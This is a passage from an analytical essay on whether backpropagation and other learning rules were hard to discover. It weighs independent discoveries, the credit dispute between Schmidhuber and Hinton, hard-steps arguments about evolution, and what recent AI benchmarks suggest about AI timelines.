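The choice of example can also mislead us. A historian who examined 200 discoveries, each with an m of 0.01, should expect to find about one with a second discoverer. If she wrote only about that one and quoted odds of 170 to 1, she would be treating an ordinary coincidence as strong evidence. Anyone who picks backpropagation because so many people discovered it risks the same mistake. The risk is smaller here because there are not 200 important learning rules to choose from, and the delta rule also had more than one discoverer.

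### How independent were the discoverers of backpropagation?

Linnainmaa is the clearest case of independent discovery after the control theorists, because studying rounding errors leads to the backward calculation without any ideas from rocket control or neural networks. He might have met related ideas when he studied optimisation, but his version was more general than Kelley's and Bryson's. Griewank traces the idea to Linnainmaa's work on rounding errors and mentions no source in control theory.

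Werbos's case is harder to judge. He had studied control theory, and Yu-Chi Ho, who sat on his Harvard committee, had written a textbook with Bryson in 1969. Schmidhuber cites that book among the works that described gradient descent by repeated use of the chain rule. Werbos called his own method "dynamic feedback", and Liu wonders whether the name echoes the control theorists' dynamic programming.

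Yet Ho's scepticism about the method would be odd if he had supplied the idea or even recognised it. Werbos could still have learned the mathematics from a course or a book. Liu thinks that control theory "practically compels us to find backpropagation", and if that is right, anyone who had studied it was already close to the discovery. It is therefore safer not to count Werbos as an independent discoverer of the backward calculation. His use of it to train hidden layers is more likely to have been independent, since no one in control theory is known to have published that before him.

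Rumelhart knew what he was looking for. Rosenblatt's attempt and the delta rule had given him the direction of the calculation and the formula for the last layer, but he still had to find the rule for hidden units. Knowing both was not enough for Widrow, who had helped invent the delta rule and had argued with Rosenblatt about how to build his machine.

The main evidence that Rumelhart didn't know about Werbos or the control theorists is his own word, which Hinton supports. Neither is neutral, but their behaviour fits this account. Rumelhart took a detour through linear units that he wouldn't have needed if he had read Bryson or Werbos. He and Hinton also doubted the method for a long time, which would be strange if they had borrowed it from Werbos, because they would have known that it had already worked on real data.

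The other cases are less certain. Hachtel's group extended a known method from control theory. Ostrovskii worked in another field that used control theory, and there is too little evidence to tell what he had read. Speelpenning, Baur and Strassen all published after Linnainmaa's English paper of 1976, although there is no evidence that they knew of it.

Moré's challenge gave Griewank a hint, and five years earlier Wolfe had written in a journal that computing a function and its gradient together usually takes only about 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone. David Parker and Yann LeCun published in 1985, about two years after Rumelhart began showing his method to colleagues. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams accepted both discoveries as independent, and they had little reason to do so if they suspected otherwise.

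A strict count includes only people who had no known or likely way to learn the method from someone else. A loose count includes everyone who had some version of it, including doubtful cases. The control theorists count as one group in both.

| What counts as the discovery | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|
| The backward calculation, for any purpose | 3: the control theorists, Linnainmaa, Rumelhart | 12 |
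| Using it to train hidden layers | 2: Werbos, Rumelhart | 5, adding Amari, Parker and LeCun |
| All of that, plus showing that hidden layers learn something useful | 1: Rumelhart's group | 4, adding Amari, Parker and LeCun |

Alexander Galushkin would add one to the loose counts if someone confirmed his claim from the Russian text.

The counts range from 1 to 12, but they don't all bear on the same question. The backward calculation has at least three good claims to independent discovery, spanning 22 years and three unrelated problems, so it is very unlikely to have been extremely hard for people with mathematical training. The evidence about training hidden layers is weaker because it depends on two people, and a modest chance of hidden contact between them would reduce the odds in the simple model from 170:1 to about 8:1. Rumelhart's demonstration is the only one in the strict count, but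 that is weak evidence that it was hard, because the *Nature* paper gave everyone else a reason to stop trying.

### The dispute over priority

Much of the evidence for these counts comes from arguments about who deserves the credit. In a July 2014 message to a machine-learning mailing list, Schmidhuber traced the roots of backpropagation to control theory. He credited Linnainmaa with the first explicit and efficient version for networks of any shape, though Linnainmaa never mentioned neural networks. He wrote that Werbos included a preliminary discussion of neural networks in his 1974 thesis and described the first proper application of the method to them in 1981. He also wrote that the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "significantly contributed to the popularisation" of the method.

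This case rests mainly on publication dates, which support it strongly. Schmidhuber is also careful about its weakest point, allowing that the refinements missing from the control theorists' versions may have seemed obvious to them.

The argument became more personal when Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize. Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique listing six false or misleading attributions in the prize announcement, including the invention of backpropagation. He also complained that Hinton's best-known papers had left out relevant earlier work. He argues that credit for inventing a method should go to its inventor, not to whoever popularised it, who should be credited only for that, and that someone who reinvents a method and later learns of the original must at least make that clear.

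Hinton replied on Reddit that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and admitted that their first publications failed to cite earlier inventors because they didn't know the history. He claimed instead to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which he thought was what made it popular.

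Rumelhart had taken a similar view in the 1995 interview that Liu quotes. He considered the various versions "independent discoveries, at least three and maybe more". He knew by then of the work in control theory, but said that no one had really done anything with it, whereas his group had realised what the method could do. He also conceded that his group should perhaps have looked for precursors and "done better scholarship".

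Rumelhart was wrong that no one had done anything with the earlier versions. Control theorists used theirs to improve flight paths, and Werbos used his to forecast politics. Rumelhart's claim is more defensible if he meant that no one had used them to show what hidden layers could learn.

Schmidhuber, Hinton and Rumelhart disagree less than the tone of the dispute suggests. All three accept that other people had the method first and that the 1986 work made it popular. They differ over how much credit a rediscoverer owes predecessors he hadn't heard of, and over whether finding out what a method can do is part of discovering it. More documents can't resolve either question, though they could establish who published what and when.

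Liu tries to separate the two kinds of credit by judging each person on "priority", for being early, and "paternity", for having influenced the later field. Liu gives Linnainmaa only priority, Rumelhart only paternity, and Werbos both, and thinks Werbos most deserves to be called the originator. The verdict on Werbos's paternity is the most doubtful, because Rumelhart denied having known his work.

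Evidence that strengthens a claim to credit can weaken the case that a discovery was easy. If letters turned up showing that Rumelhart had read Werbos's thesis, Schmidhuber's complaint would become much more serious, and the case that backpropagation was easy to find would become weaker.

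## Were learning rules a hard step for the design of AI?

Learning rules probably weren't extremely hard for engineers with mathematical training to discover. But a learning rule is only one of the things evolution had to produce on the way to human intelligence, so its relevance to artificial intelligence depends on how the argument from evolution works.

### From evolution to engineers

Shulman and Bostrom call their version the argument from problem difficulty. In slightly simplified form, it has four premises and a conclusion.

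1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

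Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence, and they grant that engineers will probably succeed at a task that isn't extremely difficult. Most of their paper is about whether intelligence was hard for evolution to produce. They compare two extremes, in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, but there are many possible rates between these, such as one in 1,000.

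Shulman and Bostrom spend much less time on the step from evolution to engineers. Someone optimistic about human problem-solving might accept it, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone optimistic enough wouldn't need evolution at all, since that person would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution.

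The history of learning rules provides some of this outside evidence. Brains need some way to learn from experience, and we know roughly how well engineers did when they looked for ways to make machines do the same.

In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman describes evolution as trying small random changes across large populations and many generations. Engineers have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory and plan ahead. He lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as fairly hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. Learning rules may be another example, because Widrow and Hoff could differentiate a formula, which evolution can't do.

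Shulman points out that if engineers usually search better than evolution does, the difficulty of evolving a feature is roughly an upper limit on the difficulty of engineering it. This limit is only useful if we know how hard the feature was to evolve, and we can't infer that from the fact that it evolved if we would exist only where it did.

### Five locks and one hour

The times that evolution took can mislead us about how difficult its steps were. Hanson (1998) shows why with a lock-picking example in *The Great Filter*. A person has one hour to open five locks in order. The first lock has one dial, the second has two, and so on up to five. Each dial has ten numbers, so each lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before. Hanson worked out the average times in the rare cases where all five locks open within the hour.

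| Lock | Usual average time | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

The average time left over at the end is also 14 minutes. With these locks, only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

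A single lock makes it easier to see why this happens. A lock that takes 10 hours on average opens within the first hour about 9.5% of the time, and one that takes 100 hours does so about 1% of the time. For both locks, the chance of success is small and almost the same in each minute of that hour. Successes within the hour are therefore spread almost evenly across it, and their average time is just under 30 minutes for either lock, even though one is ten times harder to open.

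### Counting the hard steps on Earth

Carter applied similar reasoning to the history of life. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and he thought the planet would stay habitable for about 10 billion years, the lifetime of the Sun. He asked how long intelligence usually takes to evolve on a planet like Earth, and considered three possibilities.

If evolution usually takes much less time than the Sun lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It could usually take about as long as the Sun lasts, but Carter saw no reason for the speed of evolution to match the life of a star. To illustrate how unusual such a match would be, *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, only 38 of which are within a factor of ten of one year.

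That leaves the possibility that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the Sun lasts. If so, it evolves on very few planets, but everyone who asks the question lives on one of them. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

The same model limits how many hard steps there could have been. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed, the share that finish within a fraction f of the available time is therefore fⁿ. Scientists expect the Earth to stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. With one hard step, about 80% of successful planets would finish at least that early. With seven, 21% would, according to a calculation by Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom report. With 20, only about 1% would.

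*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* gives n/(n + 1) of the available time as the average point at which n hard steps are completed, which matches the Earth's 80% when n is 4. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) estimates roughly 3 to 9 hard steps, based on major events in the Earth's history.

These estimates are very uncertain because they come from one planet. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) considers how much we can learn from a single success 80% of the way through the available time. In the model, success at almost exactly that point is most likely with four or five hard steps, but only about twice as likely as with one. The timing is therefore good evidence against dozens of hard steps, but it doesn't help much in choosing between smaller numbers.

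Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. With seven hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the average gap would be 700 million years, so even one in the last 6 million years would be surprising. AI designers therefore probably don't need to reproduce a long series of extremely lucky inventions that chimpanzees lack.

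It is less informative about learning rules. Nervous systems appeared less than a billion years ago, and if there was one hard step every 700 million years, one could have occurred at about that time. Shulman also considers that an early hard step may have gone unnoticed, such as a brain design that happened to work well when enlarged. A good learning rule could have been a step of this kind.

### A history with no hard steps

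Carter's argument assumes that the speed of evolution is unrelated to changes in the Sun or the planet. Mills and colleagues reject this assumption in their reassessment, which Smithsonian Magazine reports was published in *Science Advances* on 14 February 2025. Their main reason for thinking the Earth took so long to become habitable for humans is oxygen. They estimate from the highest places where people live permanently that humans need 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived here for about the last 9% of the Earth's history. On this timescale, humans arrived fairly soon after it became possible.

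Mills and colleagues also question whether an innovation that seems to have evolved only once must have been improbable, since other origins may have disappeared without a trace. For instance, plants and most algae inherited their ability to photosynthesise from an ancient cell that took in a bacterium. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, scientists would almost certainly not know that the same thing had happened twice.

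An early success can also prevent later ones. The first organisms to evolve an innovation may fill the available niche, or change the environment so much that no others can start from the same point. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

These explanations might also apply to nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. The first animals with neurons may have prevented other lineages from slowly evolving them from scratch. If so, neurons and their learning rules could have been fairly easy to evolve, even if they evolved only once.

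In *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), Hanson replied that any one of the major changes might have had to wait for the right conditions, but that this leaves some facts unexplained. The major changes are spaced roughly evenly through the Earth's history, and the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable is about as long as a typical gap between them. We would expect both from a series of hard steps, and Hanson thinks the second would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. He also thinks the universe looks too empty for intelligent life to be common. Mills and colleagues put less weight on this apparent emptiness, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky for signs of technology.

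The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between the most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2–0.4 billion, or a quarter to a half of the average. Hanson gives a standard deviation of at least 76% of the average for the hard-steps model, so the gaps are more regular than the model usually predicts. There are only a few gaps, so this could be chance. But researchers have also used even spacing to choose candidates, which would make the gaps look regular whether or not the steps were hard.

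Mills and colleagues propose testing their model against Carter's by using telescopes to look for oxygen-rich atmospheres on Earth-like planets. If there were no hard steps, such atmospheres should be common on the planets that are old enough.

Neither side says much about learning. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Carter's original two, quoted in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Learning seems to be missing because no one considered it separately, not because anyone ruled it out.

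### What our existence required

Humans could not exist unless their ancestors had evolved some way to learn, so the fact that learning evolved at least once is little evidence of how hard it was to evolve. This doesn't apply to abilities that only other animals have. Shulman uses sonar as an example, since people could exist on a planet where no animal had evolved it.

Shulman and Bostrom show how much we can learn from such cases. Suppose that animals evolve sonar either on 1% of planets with observers like us or on all of them, and we start out thinking these possibilities equally likely. Finding sonar on Earth should make us think the second is 100 times as likely as the first.

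Backpropagation is like sonar in that people could have existed, studied mathematics and wondered how hard AI is without anyone ever finding it, as they did before 1960. If it had been extremely hard to find, we would expect to live in a world without it. This is an inference from Shulman and Bostrom's argument, which they don't apply to engineers' discoveries. The only extra assumption is that observers can exist without the discovery, which is plainly true.

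Some philosophers would disagree that the evolution of intelligence is so uninformative. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to create ten people or 1,000, each in a numbered room, and one of them learns that she is in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, the approach used so far, she reasons as if she were a random member of whichever group exists. Her chance of being in room 7 would be 1 in 10 in the smaller group and 1 in 1,000 in the larger, so she should think the smaller group is 100 times as likely.

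Under the rival self-indication assumption, she should also favour possibilities in which more people exist. Before she learns her room number, she should think the larger group is 100 times as likely. Learning the number then cancels this out and leaves even odds. By the same principle, we should be almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because far more observers would exist if it were easy. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some may object to reaching such a strong conclusion almost without looking at the evidence.

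Whitmire objects to Carter on different grounds. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), he argues that we should judge evidence we already have by how likely it was beforehand. Suppose life had a 90% chance of starting on Earth if that is easy and a one in a million chance if it is hard. Whitmire would then say that life's existence here favours the easy possibility by 900,000 to 1, while Carter would say it favours neither, because we were bound to observe it.

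Whichever view is right, the engineers' record is evidence of how hard the learning rules were for engineers to discover. It matters most to people who agree with Carter, because on his view the evolutionary record provides so little evidence.

A different bias remains, because we can only count the learning rules that someone found, which makes the length of the search less informative. Suppose backpropagation was so hard that finding it would take thousands of years on average, but someone happened to find it between 1960 and 2026. The discovery was about equally likely in each of those 66 years, so there was a 15% chance that it would come in the first ten, as it seems to have done. If finding it took ten years on average, the chance was 63%. The short search therefore favours the easier possibility by only about four to one, and the repeated discoveries are much better evidence.

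We also know about some of the failures, including those of Rosenblatt and Widrow, but these were failures to find a rule that other people later found. If human-level intelligence needs a learning rule that no one has discovered yet, the history of the delta rule and backpropagation could be exactly the same.

### Hints, different rules and head starts

Engineers knew from the start that learning was possible, because they had brains as examples. People search longer when they know a problem has a solution, and the example may also suggest where to look. Rosenblatt based his machines on ideas about nerve cells, and Werbos started from Freud's picture of the mind.

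But Linnainmaa and the control theorists got to the backward calculation without trying to imitate a brain. The brain's example also did harm, since the idea that neurons are either on or off helped to keep researchers using threshold units. Brains probably helped more by suggesting that anyone should train a network at all. AI engineers still have that help, and they can learn more by dissecting brains and recording from them. If we want to know how hard AI is for these engineers, we should take such hints into account. The hints matter much more if we want to draw conclusions about evolution, which had nothing to copy.

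Another objection is that brains may not use backpropagation. If they don't, engineers found a different solution from evolution's, and their success doesn't show that evolution's was easy to find. This possibility is a good reason not to treat the two records as measurements of the same thing.

The possibility that brains don't use backpropagation is a weaker objection to the claim about engineers, who only need a rule that works. If brains use another rule, there are at least two good solutions, and a problem with several solutions is usually easier than a problem with one. Automated searches have also found more than one workable rule. The objection would be more serious if the brain's rule could do something essential that backpropagation can't. In that case, engineers might have found an easy rule that is good enough for many tasks but not yet found the hard one.

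The people who discovered these rules also benefited greatly from centuries of mathematics and from human intelligence, which evolution had taken billions of years to produce. Evolution had to produce learning in animals that couldn't reason about it. Automated searches also work without calculus, but their designers decided what to search for and which operations the searches could use.

This head start makes it very hard to infer from the engineers' record that learning was easy to evolve. It doesn't affect the inference about AI in the same way, because today's engineers have the same intelligence and more mathematics. But the record is evidence only of what is easy once an intelligent, scientific civilisation exists, not of how much luck it took to get one.

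### Does backpropagation scale to general intelligence?

A learning rule can work well on some problems without leading anywhere near human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem about clever animals. Octopus brains may use methods that would be hard to build on, just as chess programs beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks.

In 1986 there was little evidence either way, because backpropagation had solved only small puzzles. There is much more now. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026),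 METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Both models are neural networks trained by backpropagation, so the rule now works on far harder problems than puzzles with two inputs.

Long tasks with clear goals don't cover the full range of human work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show the limit of what agents could do, but they suggest that there still was one in mid-2026.

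Yann LeCun, who discovered a variant of backpropagation himself, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). The progress that METR measured doesn't refute him, because a system can improve quickly for years and still lack something essential.

But even if LeCun is right about language models, backpropagation may not be the cause, since many other kinds of network, including image recognisers, also learn by it. His view would count against the learning rule only if no network could learn the missing ability by gradient descent, which is a much stronger claim.

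Shulman and Bostrom describe a related danger in evolution. The first kind of nervous system to appear might take over every niche and stop a better kind from evolving, even if the first kind could never lead to human-level intelligence. They suggest that engineers could get stuck in a similar way, although people are better than evolution at switching to another approach. This is a reasonable worry, because neural networks trained by backpropagation now attract so much of the field's money and talent.

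### The other ingredients

Even if backpropagation is good enough, the hard part of building AI may be the architecture, the training data or the computing power. Deep networks didn't start winning contests regularly until 23 years after the *Nature* paper, which supports this objection.

An AI model's performance can depend heavily on things other than its learning rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of environments that people can solve but that AI models at first could not. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored below 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model had already been trained, so a better learning rule can't explain the difference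 between those two scores.

Computing power could be an even bigger obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom consider a second version of the evolutionary argument, in which engineers simulate evolution until it produces intelligence. They estimate that repeating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16. Engineers who already have a learning rule can skip the work of finding one through simulation, but no one knows how much of the total that work makes up.

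This objection is mostly right. Learning rules are one necessary ingredient of AI, and the fact that they were easy to discover doesn't show that the other ingredients were.

How much the discovery should change someone's mind depends on where they expected the difficulty to be. Suppose AI needs five ingredients, and someone thinks each has an independent 50% chance of being extremely hard to find. She should think there is a 1 in 32 chance that none is extremely hard. Finding out that the learning rule wasn't raises that chance only to 1 in 16. But if she had given the learning rule a 90% chance of being extremely hard and each of the other four a 10% chance, the same news would raise it from about 7% to 66%.

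Other researchers have held views similar to the second person's. Shulman and Bostrom thought that early neurons were among the more plausible places for a hidden difficulty, and the neural-network researchers of the 1960s thought the lack of a way to train hidden layers was holding them back. Most researchers today take backpropagation for granted, so learning that people found it several times should change their expectations much less than the second person's.

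### Three different claims

People can easily slide from one claim about ease to another, and the engineers' record supports them to very different degrees.

The record of independent discovery gives good support to the claim that engineers could find a usable learning rule without extraordinary luck. They found the delta rule soon after they began to look for self-adjusting filters, and several people derived backpropagation's backward calculation for unrelated purposes. Calling backpropagation easy to find would still be an exaggeration, since capable groups spent years trying to train hidden layers and gave up. The claim also applies only to people who know calculus and to rules that work on the kinds of problems engineers have tried.

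The record is much weaker evidence that learning was easy to evolve. It shows that simple, effective rules exist, and evolution could not have found one if they didn't. But a rule that can be written in one line of algebra might need complicated machinery in a living cell, and engineers never had to build that machinery by random mutation.

Biology provides some better evidence. Mills and colleagues mention that animals with simple nerve nets and no true brain can learn in simple ways. They also trace the electrical excitability of nerve cells back to microbes, which use it to sense changes around them. This suggests that evolution had useful parts to start from, but it doesn't show on how many planets life would get from those parts to learning.

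Even repeated evolution can mislead us about how hard a trait was to evolve. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that all of them use proteins called opsins, which a common ancestor already had. If opsins were the hard part, we could not tell by counting how many times eyes evolved. Likewise, the hard part of learning could have been evolving the neurons that animals share.

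This history lends the least support to the claim that human-level AI is near. Knowing that learning rules were not a hard step removes one reason to think that AI might be centuries away. But it doesn't help us tell whether AI is five years away or fifty, because that depends on how many other problems remain and how hard they are. Someone estimating the date would learn more from what current systems can and can't do than from the history of learning rules.
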